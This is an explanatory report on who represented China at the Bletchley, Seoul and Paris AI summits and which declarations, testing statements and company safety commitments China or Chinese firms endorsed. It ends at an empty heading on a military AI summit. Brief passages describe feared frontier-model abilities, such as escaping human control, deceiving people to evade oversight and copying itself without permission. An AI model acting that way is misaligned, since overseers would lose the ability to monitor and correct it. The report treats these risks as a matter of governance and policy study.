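# Who represented China at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits, and what China signed

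## What were the AI summits, and how did China come to be invited?

China took part in the first three international AI summits, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led its delegation to Bletchley Park, and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led the one to Paris. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the Paris statement. It attended the ministers' session in Seoul but is not named in the government texts issued there.

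### The series

Rishi Sunak, then UK Prime Minister, called the first AI summit for 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north of London. It focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) identified two kinds of risk. The first was misuse, such as an attacker using a model to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and the second was loss of control over advanced systems that people had meant to align with their intentions. The organisers left misinformation, bias and mass automation mainly to existing forums and national governments.

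The UK government had published five objectives on 4 September: a shared understanding of frontier risks, a process for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, joint research, and a showcase of the good that safe AI could do. Officials planned for around 100 participants. About 150 came, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

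South Korea and Britain co-hosted a smaller follow-up, partly online, on 21 and 22 May 2024. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". The ministers' agenda covered energy use and jobs as well as model safety. Some observers complained that the new topics diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, acknowledges that the complaint has some merit and adds that French officials already expected safety to be only one of five topics at the next meeting.

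France and India co-chaired that meeting, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The text before governments, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has six main priorities, including wider access to AI, less market concentration, the future of work and environmental sustainability. Safety appears only in a list of desirable qualities and in a short paragraph that commends the two earlier summits.

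### What it means to sign a summit text

Officials settle most of the wording of a summit statement before the delegations arrive. This process is unusually well documented for the Paris statement because the European Union needed its members' consent. On 2 December 2024, member states authorised the European Commission to negotiate, and the Commission handed over the final version on 4 February 2025 (Council of the EU, 2025). Every member state voted in favour on 6 February, four days before the summit opened (Council of the EU, *End of Written Procedure*, 2025). The circulated text still had "XX" in place of the number of participating countries. By the time the summit opened, a government's main remaining choice was whether to sign.

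None of these texts is a treaty, and a government that ignores one risks some embarrassment but no legal consequences. The Commission described the Paris statements in advance as a "non-binding instrument", and Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) also called the Bletchley agreement "non-binding". In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments "affirm" and "resolve", promise to act "as appropriate", and allow that their approaches may differ with national circumstances and laws. The declaration has no clause on ratification, monitoring or penalties.

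"Signed" is also imprecise, because the Declaration has no signature block. It ends with "The countries represented were" and a list of 29 names, made up of 28 countries and the European Union. This may be why Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, counted 29 countries. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, told delegates that every nation represented had signed the Declaration. The chair's summary uses the more careful "agreed to".

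Even "represented" doesn't quite describe the countries listed in the Declaration, because attending a summit is separate from endorsing its text. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) attendee list, last updated the day before the summit, includes New Zealand, which joined the Declaration only on 23 October 2024, and omits Chile, which was in the Declaration from the start. A country endorses a summit text, or signs it in the ordinary journalistic sense, by being listed among its supporters.

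### A wide meeting and a narrow one

Bletchley and Seoul both had a wide meeting for all the invited governments and a much smaller one for leaders. On the first day at Bletchley, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme, governments, companies, academics and civil society groups split into roundtables on misuse, sudden leaps in capability, loss of control and the effects of AI on society. On the second day, Sunak convened a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, met her foreign counterparts. eNCA reported that China attended the first day but was not invited to the more sensitive closed discussions on the second.

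Sunak's small group produced a chair's statement on government testing of new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU as participants, but not China.

The Seoul summit followed the Bletchley pattern but held the leaders' session first. According to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) programme, a "limited number of participants" joined that session on 21 May, led by President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak, and representatives of 30 countries were due at the ministers' session the next day. CSIS notes that the organisers followed the Bletchley guest list and again invited China only to the ministers' meeting.

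The same ten countries backed the Seoul Declaration and the safety-testing statement: the members of the G7, plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore. The hosts did not invite China to the leaders' sessions, so its absence from the two leaders' texts is not evidence that it refused to sign them. Its absence from the ministers' text in Seoul needs another explanation, since the participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes China.

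The Paris summit was more open, at least in its main statement. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries and regional blocs that signed it, and RTHK (2025) reported that China was one of them.

### Who speaks for China on AI

Several Chinese bodies work in this field. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the delegation to Bletchley Park, according to *China takes safety initiative at AI summit in England* (Xing, 2023), published in the state-owned China Daily. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes and explains the government's positions, and China's ambassador to the United Nations circulates them there. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, is also involved. In the same week as the Bletchley summit, one of its bureau directors, Gao Lin, set out plans to promote China's AI principles at major events and use them to guide technical standards,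 according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting.

State-backed academics are another channel. The Chinese Academy of Sciences appears under "academia and civil society" on the British lists for both Bletchley and Seoul, although it is the state's national research academy. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher, works at its Institute of Automation. Someone in that position can speak in a personal capacity about extreme risks, and the government can cite or disown the speech. Academics cannot commit China to a text, and neither can companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which were also on the Bletchley list.

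China sent a vice premier to Paris, a much more senior politician than the vice minister it sent to Bletchley Park. A vice minister is one of several deputies to the minister in charge of a single ministry. A vice premier oversees several ministries and ranks directly below the premier, who heads the government. Vice premiers are two grades above vice ministers, with full ministers in between. Rank is only a rough guide to how seriously a government takes a subject, because hosts also decide what level of guest to ask for. Politicians more senior than Wu have also spoken about AI safety outside the summits. *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) cites Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi, who have both called for measures to prevent loss of human control.

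### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, on 18 October 2023, Xi Jinping announced China's own Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, which centred on China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) the same day. The ambassador's covering letter to the Secretary-General followed, published by the United Nations as *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). Chinese state television reported that Wu would raise the Initiative at Bletchley, and the chair's summary mentions it among other national and regional efforts.

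The English version of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) contains eleven proposals, several of which deal with safety in terms close to the British ones. China calls for testing and assessment based on levels of risk, AI that "always remains under human control", and joint work against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. It also asks all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent with military AI.

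Other proposals are about power between states:

- All countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system.
- Suppliers of AI products should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to, and nobody should use AI to interfere in another country's affairs.
- China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. It also opposes disruption of the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".
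- Developing countries should have more say and more help, AI technology should be available on open-source terms, and governments should discuss an international AI institution within the United Nations.

The United States had tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips the day before Xi's speech, and Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) describes the speech's language on supply chains as an apparent reply to them.

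A Chinese delegate could therefore endorse British wording on misuse and loss of control without departing from the Initiative. The delegate could also cite it against the chip controls and, on a natural reading, against any exclusive group of like-minded states. The summits later turned towards access and development, which suited China better than the Bletchley agenda had, because help for poorer countries is prominent in the Initiative and risk from frontier models is only part of it.

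### The row over the invitation

Britain invited China at a time of strained relations. The government had described China in its strategy as an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge". Ministers had barred Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, from the country's 5G network, and had joined allies in blaming state-backed Chinese actors for the 2021 attack on Microsoft's Exchange email software. In September 2023, news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. The researcher denied wrongdoing.

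James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed the invitation on 19 September. He argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI while excluding one of the leading AI nations, according to Hughes (2023) in *China invited to Rishi Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row*. Some Conservative backbenchers wanted the government to classify China formally as a threat. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, had already said that China should stay out because it was not part of the "free world", according to HuffPost UK.

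More than five weeks passed between the invitation and public confirmation that China had accepted. Sunak's two representatives for the summit, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, had begun talks with other governments in early September, and they now had to agree with Beijing how China would take part. Clifford also defended the policy at home, arguing in a magazine article quoted by PoliticsHome that the conversation had to include countries "with whom we have profound differences". On 17 October the science department replied to an MP who had asked for its assessment of the effect on national security. The answer, in UK Parliament's *China* (2023), repeats Cleverly's case for the invitation nearly word for word and does not assess the security risk.

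On 26 October Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, confirmed in a radio interview that China had accepted. "We do expect them to come," he said, as quoted in LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023), but he added that ministers would wait to see who turned up. Four days later Chatham House still thought China might withdraw at the last minute because of the new American chip controls.

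Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked for the invitation to be withdrawn. Forrest and Devlin (2023) set out the objections in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*. Truss argued that Beijing treats AI as a means of state control, that the worries behind the Huawei decision should have applied to the invitation too, and that nobody could reasonably expect China to keep to what the summit agreed. Duncan Smith thought that engagement made Britain look weak. But Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pushed for a tougher line on Beijing, called the invitation "broadly good news", though he warned that China might learn what everyone else was doing and then go its own way.

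Sunak (2023) answered the same day in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. He said inviting China had been right, even if it was not easy. When questioned afterwards, he admitted he was not 100 per cent certain that the Chinese would come.

China attended, and on 2 November Sunak said of those who had opposed the invitation and those who had thought agreement with China impossible: "Both were wrong." The Declaration showed that agreement was possible. Singer, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, later judged the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct". The summit's design partly addressed Seely's worry by keeping China out of the leaders' talks on testing. Truss's main objection was about compliance, which can hardly be tested because the Declaration contains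 few concrete duties and no monitoring.

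## Who spoke for China at Bletchley Park, and what did China agree to?

Wu Zhaohui spoke for the Chinese government at the summit. China endorsed two texts there: the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023 and, a day later, an agreement to support an international scientific report on frontier AI. China is not named in the safety-testing statement of 2 November, and accounts differ on whether Wu took part in any of that day's meetings.

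### The delegation and the other Chinese guests

At a conference in Beijing that summer, Wu had suggested that ChatGPT would bring a "new industrial revolution" and change how people work and how companies make money, according to CSIS's *Wu Zhaohui, Member of the Party Group and Vice Minister*.

Officials from the foreign ministry came to Britain with Wu. CIO News' *China's Vice Science and Technology Minister Attends UK AI Security Summit* counts them as part of his team, together with people from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent. The UK government's attendee list separates the government delegates from the academy and the companies. Only the government delegates could commit China to a text. The list also includes Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety.

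The list covers organisations, not individuals, so it doesn't identify the foreign ministry officials or the people the two companies sent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* adds one name, that of its chief executive, Brian Tse. Concordia AI describes all four Chinese organisations as non-governmental, including the state academy.

### Wu's speech

Wu spoke at the opening plenary on 1 November, sharing the stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. He introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative and took most of his points from it.

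He said that countries of every size "have equal rights to develop and use AI", in the official translation that Coulter, Sandle and James quoted for Reuters. He also called for countries to share AI knowledge and make the technology available to the public "on open source terms".

On safety, Wu offered more dialogue with all sides and Chinese help in building an international mechanism for governing AI. Participation would be "global" according to Reuters, "broad" according to Concordia AI and "universal" according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), all of which suggest more than a small group of rule-makers. Gale and Xing (2023) reported in China Daily's *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* that Wu wanted developing countries to be better represented and the Global South to have more say.

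Other passages were close to the British agenda. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) quotes Wu's call for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and reports his insistence that AI must always remain under human control. He thought AI could itself help prevent risks. He also made pursuing AI's benefits conditional on "ensuring social security", by which the translator presumably meant public safety, not welfare payments.

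Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Henshall that the speech's line about equal rights alluded to American restrictions on chip exports. He also pointed out that China benefits from the open release of models, which some people in the West had begun to question for fear of misuse. His reading of the speech is plausible, since the United States had recently tightened those restrictions. But Wu seems to have left out the Initiative's bluntest language, on exclusive groups and coercive measures, since neither Reuters nor Xinhua reported any of it from the speech.

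According to Xinhua, the delegation as a whole also asked other countries to give development and security equal importance, promoted three broader Chinese initiatives on development, security and civilisation, and planned talks with individual governments. In a caption published in The New Times' *Global forum on AI addresses ethics, sovereignty concerns*, Xinhua reported that the talks took place but did not identify the other countries.

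### Zeng Yi's roundtable

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the second of the eight roundtables on the first day. The official programme lists the topics without the chairs, but the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries published that evening or soon after, lists "Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences" as the chair. He was the only chair from a Chinese institution. Four of the other seven held government posts in Britain, Canada or Singapore.

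His session covered unpredictable leaps in what frontier models can do. Participants expected further surprises as investment grew, partly because models can connect to other systems in more combinations than anyone can check before release. They wanted rigorous testing in secure conditions and did not think the promised benefits justified rushing it. They were also wary of open models, because openness helps research but nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once it is out. The roundtable, under its Chinese chair, recorded this main objection to open-source terms on the same day that a Chinese minister recommended them in a speech.

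That objection can't be attributed to Zeng, because British officials, as hosts of the summit, discussed the points with each chair and published them without attributing any to individuals. No transcript of the session or account of it by Zeng appears to be public. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* quotes remarks made elsewhere at the summit by a speaker identified as "Yi", apparently Zeng, who thought that every country should have an AI safety institute and that the world needed an "AI safety network".

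### The scientists' statement from Ditchley Park

Zeng's views on extreme risk are easier to find in a statement he signed just before the summit. In October 2023, scientists from China, the United States, Canada, Britain and elsewhere in Europe met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The conveners were Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

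The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) on 31 October, the day before the summit opened. The statement's 19 signatories include Zeng, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. They saw a serious risk that future systems "may escape human control altogether" and believed that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades.

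Their proposals went well beyond anything that governments accepted at Bletchley Park:

- Developers would have to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives.
- Governments would monitor large data centres and require independent audits of frontier developers.
- Governments would agree on red lines and shut down any AI system that crossed one, along with all its copies.
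- Leading developers would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and public funders would put at least the same proportion into safety and governance research.

None of this was Chinese government policy. Concordia AI noted at the time that China already had registration and security reviews for algorithms, but these did not focus on frontier model safety. The convenors from Tsinghua also did not represent their university at the summit, since Tsinghua is not on the British attendee list.

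The scientists did have links to the state, however. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang had just co-written a paper on extreme AI risks with two other Chinese professors, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, who both sat on an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology. Drexel told Henshall that he would not be surprised if its Chinese authors had cleared the paper with officials first. That is a guess, and even if he was right, permission to publish would not amount to official agreement.

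### What China endorsed in the Declaration

Governments had agreed on the Bletchley Declaration before Wu spoke. In its strongest sentence on risk, they warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They attributed the danger to misuse and problems of control, the summit's two main concerns, and admitted that nobody fully understands what these models can do. The declaration does not include the word "existential", which the Ditchley scientists had used.

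The governments then set a two-part agenda. First, they would identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them. Second, they would develop "respective risk-based policies", meaning each country would write its own. The second part includes evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and more transparency from companies, but no government promised to adopt any specific measure.

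The declaration allows for national circumstances and laws twice, in this agenda and in an earlier passage where the governments accept that a country may classify risks in its own way.

This latitude was useful to China. Three weeks before the summit, a Chinese standards committee had published draft security requirements for generative AI services. The draft lists 31 kinds of security problem, including content that violates "socialist core values". Providers would have to check 4,000 items of training data by hand, with at least 96 per cent passing, and put 1,000 test questions to the model. Concordia AI observed that the draft focused more on content control, discrimination and privacy than on frontier risks, though regulators could later adapt such methods to those risks. Beijing could describe rules of this kind as risk-based policy under the Declaration, and a government that objected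 to the censorship could describe its own, quite different rules in the same way.

China got some of what Wu had asked for. The governments supported helping developing countries build AI capacity and wanted to narrow the digital divide. They did not adopt his language on equal rights or open-source terms, and referred to "existing international fora" without proposing the United Nations institution that China favours. China in turn accepted passages on human rights, privacy and transparency. The Declaration does not oblige China to change its use of computer vision for surveillance at home, which Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher, told Henshall was perhaps at odds with values in the international agreements China signs.

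After the summit, Sunak told Elon Musk that he was pleased China had taken part, and he called its signature on the joint declaration "a good start".

### The dispute over the second day

On 2 November a smaller group went further on testing. Its safety-testing statement names ten countries, the EU and ten companies or company divisions. None of the companies is Chinese, although Alibaba and Tencent were guests at the summit. The governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outside experts evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. The tests would cover dangers to national security and society. Governments planned to develop common methods, lend each other staff and, where it was safe, share results with other countries where a model would be used.

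Reuters reported that day that China's representatives "were not included in the second day of talks". The Chinese science ministry contradicted this on 3 November, telling Reuters that Wu had been present on the Thursday (*China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, 2023). He had not appeared in the official handshakes or the group photograph. The ministry referred questions about the arrangements to the British government and would not say why China had not agreed to the testing proposal. A British spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries. When a journalist asked Sunak why China had been excluded from the final day, he did not answer directly and said he had achieved the outcome he wanted.

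Both accounts may be true, because Wu could have been at Donelan's meeting with her foreign counterparts, which ran in parallel with Sunak's and would have suited his rank. Digital ministers committed to the scientific report that day, according to the UK government's summary, and China is among the countries that agreed to support it. The later invitations to Seoul also fit this pattern.

This remains an inference because the ministry, as quoted, did not specify which room Wu was in, and Reuters used "ministerial meeting" for what seems to be Sunak's own session. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), an analysis on the University of Southampton's website, places Wu in the closed-door leaders' meetings. Horsfall writes in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat* that Chinese officials attended on both days but were not invited to a public meeting on safety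 and security.

Reuters offered three possible reasons for keeping Wu out of sight. The best supported is that Britain wanted a session for like-minded governments. Dowden had told Bloomberg on the Wednesday that China might not belong in some of the sessions, which were for "like-minded countries working together". The guest list for Sunak's first session on the second day is consistent with this. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023), a preview of that day, listed the United States, several European countries, Australia, the EU and the UN, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video. It did not list China. The testing statement also describes governments working with others that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities".

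A second suggestion was that Britain wanted to present a united front and China did not back the text. This could explain why the hosts kept Wu out of the photograph, but it leaves open whether they had asked China to join the agreement. The third was protocol, since Wu was junior to the leaders who appeared, including the US vice president and the president of the European Commission. Rank might explain a missing handshake, but it is a poor explanation for China's absence from the agreement, because Wu was senior enough to represent China when it endorsed the Declaration.

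No public evidence shows that Britain offered China the testing statement. China is unlikely to have objected to testing itself, since Wu had called for a testing system the day before. It would more likely have objected to sharing the results of national security tests with the United States and its allies, which might have been just as reluctant to share theirs.

Later British wording obscured who had joined the agreement on testing. The summary issued on the day attributed the agreement to "a number of countries". A week after the summit, in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers credited "an unprecedented range of attendees" with a set of measures that included it.

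### The scientific report and China's nominee

The other outcome of 2 November had much wider support. In the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), 29 countries and the EU agreed to support an independent report on frontier AI. The 29 include China and also Mexico, which is not listed in the Declaration. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair the report and provided the secretariat. The writers were to summarise existing research without recommending policies, advised by a panel of representatives from the participating countries.

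China nominated Zeng to the panel. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim edition of May 2024, lists him as a member, as does the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list still had him as China's nominee in July 2025.

The second full edition followed in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) lists Zeng as an author, in a run of names that otherwise belong mostly to panel members, so he was almost certainly still China's nominee. The report credits 29 countries, including China, with nominating someone to the panel. The United States is not among them, although an official from its commerce department had been on the list the previous July.

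Joining the panel is a smaller commitment than endorsing a summit text. Members advise the chair, and under the British terms they are expected to promote the findings at home. For the 2026 edition they gave only technical feedback, and the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. China's nomination is evidence that it stayed in the process, but not that it accepts the report's conclusions on, for example, loss of control.

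Chinese experts other than the government's nominee also contributed to the 2026 edition. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, the two Ditchley convenors from Tsinghua, were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers.

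## Why is China missing from the Seoul texts?

China is missing from the Seoul leaders' texts because the hosts did not invite it to the leaders' session. It is also missing from the Seoul Ministerial Statement, although a Chinese representative attended the ministers' session on 22 May 2024 and every other government on the British list of participants adopted the statement. The Chinese government does not seem to have publicly explained why.

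### The leaders' texts

Ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration and its annex on cooperation in safety science by video link on 21 May. China was not invited because the organisers had mainly considered those who attended the Bletchley summit, a presidential official in Seoul said, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. China had also attended Bletchley, so the official presumably meant the leaders in Sunak's small session on the second day.

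The annex builds on that session. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), the leaders acknowledge the 2023 safety-testing statement, which their governments had joined, and state their ambition to build "an international network among key partners". The network would link AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. Members might share information about what models can do, monitor safety incidents and design tests together. Britain and the United States already had institutes, and CSIS notes that Japan, South Korea and Canada had since announced their own.

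China would probably have wanted changes to the Declaration if the hosts had asked it to join. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), as published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, commits the leaders to "protect and promote democratic values". It also supports the code of conduct for AI developers from the G7's Hiroshima Process.

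### Who was at the ministers' session

Two days before the ministers met, The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024) reported that Beijing had recently confirmed it would send a "ranking official". The British, Japanese and South Korean accounts of the session list China only as a country and do not give the official's name or post. The official was not necessarily a minister, because Japan sent a parliamentary vice-minister, who met a German state secretary there, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024).

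The UK government lists 20 governments as participants in the summit. The Japanese ministry's list for the ministers' session has the same governments except Italy. China is on both lists. The official list of supporters, in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, has 27 countries and the EU. It includes every government on the British participants list except China.

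The other eight supporters are Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria, none of which is on either list of participants. The Dutch government had said beforehand that it would not attend, according to Daily Sabah. Governments could evidently back the statement without sending anyone to Seoul.

In their notes for journalists, British officials said that China took part in person and joined the day's discussions on AI safety, and that Britain looked forward to "continued engagement with China on this work". Landi (2024) reported more directly in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* that China had been involved in the talks but did not sign. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) described China as present but "not part of the agreements".

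None of these accounts establishes that the hosts offered China the text and that China turned it down. An offer is still likely, because the hosts collected support even from eight governments that are not on the participants lists, and they had invited China to the session on which the ministers based their statement.

### What the ministers agreed

At Bletchley, governments had promised to identify risks of shared concern. The ministers in Seoul went further and described two abilities that could make a frontier model a severe risk. The first was giving meaningful help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons. The second was evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

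They also planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become severe if nobody acted to reduce them. One threshold might be a model's ability to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. Ministers hoped to develop proposals with companies, academics and civil society before the Paris summit. The British government said this was the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds for frontier AI.

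At the AI Seoul Summit, the ministers took up testing work that only ten countries and the EU had agreed to at Bletchley. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognise "our increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models that are developed in their countries and could pose severe risks. They also plan to share test data "as appropriate" and to write testing guidelines together, through their safety institutes or similar bodies.

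Much of the rest would have been easy for China to accept. The ministers wanted low-power AI chips, retraining for workers, better access to AI for small firms and universities, and more help for developing countries, which is a main theme of China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

### Why Beijing may have held back

Chinese state media did not explain China's absence. *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting* (Yang, 2024), a China Daily report, listed the governments behind the Seoul Declaration and mentioned a Chinese company's safety promises, but left out the Ministerial Statement. Trivium China, a research firm, treated the absence as deliberate in *China holds back at Seoul AI summit* (2024). China's motives have to be inferred from the text and from what China did elsewhere.

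The plan to share test data is one possible obstacle. China had no national safety institute in 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), and the local governments of Shanghai and Beijing set up comparable labs only in July and September, after the summit. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks can also reveal what a government knows and fears. But the data-sharing clause would have required very little of China, since it allows for "other relevant institutions" and lets each government decide what to share.

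China is less likely to have objected to external evaluation. Its regulators already demand access to public chatbots before release, and companies had registered 302 generative AI systems under those rules by the end of 2024. Those checks mostly don't address frontier risks, but they show that Beijing accepts the principle of testing models before public release.

Thresholds might have been more awkward, because China would have been agreeing to discuss limits on its own developers with the United States and its allies within months, while American export controls were restricting those developers' supply of chips. China did not dispute the dangers themselves. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that covered biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

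The passages on rights are a weaker explanation for China's absence. The ministers refer to "international human rights law, in accordance with each state's obligations", and elsewhere to "our shared values". But China had accepted language on human rights at Bletchley, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which is a liberal democracy, adopted the Seoul text.

The way the ministers' statement came about may have mattered more to China than any of its clauses on safety. The ministers describe their task as implementing the priorities "discussed on day 1 of the AI Seoul Summit". The hosts had left China out of that day's leaders' session. By signing, China would have accepted a junior role in a process led by the G7 and a few partners, seven months after Xi's Initiative had condemned exclusive groups. The Bletchley Declaration had not put China in that position, because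 governments endorsed it on the first day, before the smaller group met.

China's behaviour at the United Nations fits this reading. In March 2024 it joined more than 120 other countries in co-sponsoring an American General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which covered testing and evaluation as well as the digital divide. So China was willing to back an American text on AI safety that spring, in a forum where it had equal standing. This evidence is circumstantial, though. Beijing confirmed its attendance at Seoul late and may simply not have had time to clear the wording.

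### The report that China did sign

One account, the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*, contradicts the official record. It says Chinese representatives and companies attended the ministers' session and a parallel forum, "where they signed ministerial and business statements".

The first part of that claim is wrong. The ministers name their countries in the opening paragraph of the statement, and China is not among them. The British and Japanese governments published the same list of supporters separately.

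The second part is also wrong if it refers to the Seoul AI Business Pledge, the company statement from the forum. The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024) lists all 14 companies that made the pledge, and none is Chinese. Six are South Korean and the others are North American.

The foundation may have confused the pledge with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which a Chinese company had signed the day before. Its figure of 28 countries for the ministers' session could be a similar mistake. The Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024) gives the number of supporters as "28 countries and international organizations", which is 27 countries plus the EU. Bletchley also had 28 countries, including China.

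### Chinese companies and experts

The British list for Seoul included Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, but not Alibaba, which had been at Bletchley.

Brian Tse of Concordia AI spoke in the ministers' session on safety, and Concordia AI published the remarks. Tse told the ministers that one government-affiliated think tank and two state-funded labs in China were already testing for threats such as cyberattacks. Tse also called for international red lines, a testing network covering every major centre of AI development, and agreed responses if a model came close to a red line. These proposals resembled the thresholds and shared testing in the statement that China did not join, but Tse was speaking for a private organisation.

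The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were the only text from the Seoul summit with a Chinese signatory. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the first 16 companies to sign, including Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of large language models. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework would explain how the company measures severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and how it would stay below that level. If it could not, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

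Zhipu signed the commitments but was not on the list of participants. Tencent, one of Zhipu's investors, attended but did not sign. Peng Zhang, Zhipu's chief executive, said that developers had to prioritize robust safety measures. Zeng Yi and Ya-Qin Zhang, who had signed the Ditchley statement, also welcomed the commitments. Zeng wanted companies and countries to share what they learned about assessing risks, so that they did not repeat each other's mistakes, and to set compatible thresholds.

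MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records an addition to its list on that date.

It is unclear whether Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI has published the promised framework. In December 2024, all three were among 17 Chinese companies that endorsed domestic safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body close to a government think tank. The companies agreed to fund safety teams, test their models by attacking them, and allow more outside oversight. The think tank asked them to report on their progress by 15 March 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* found that the two sets of commitments were similar on transparency and research, but that the Seoul set put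 more weight on defining critical thresholds. Tencent, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei endorsed the domestic commitments but did not sign the Seoul ones.

### The military AI summit in September

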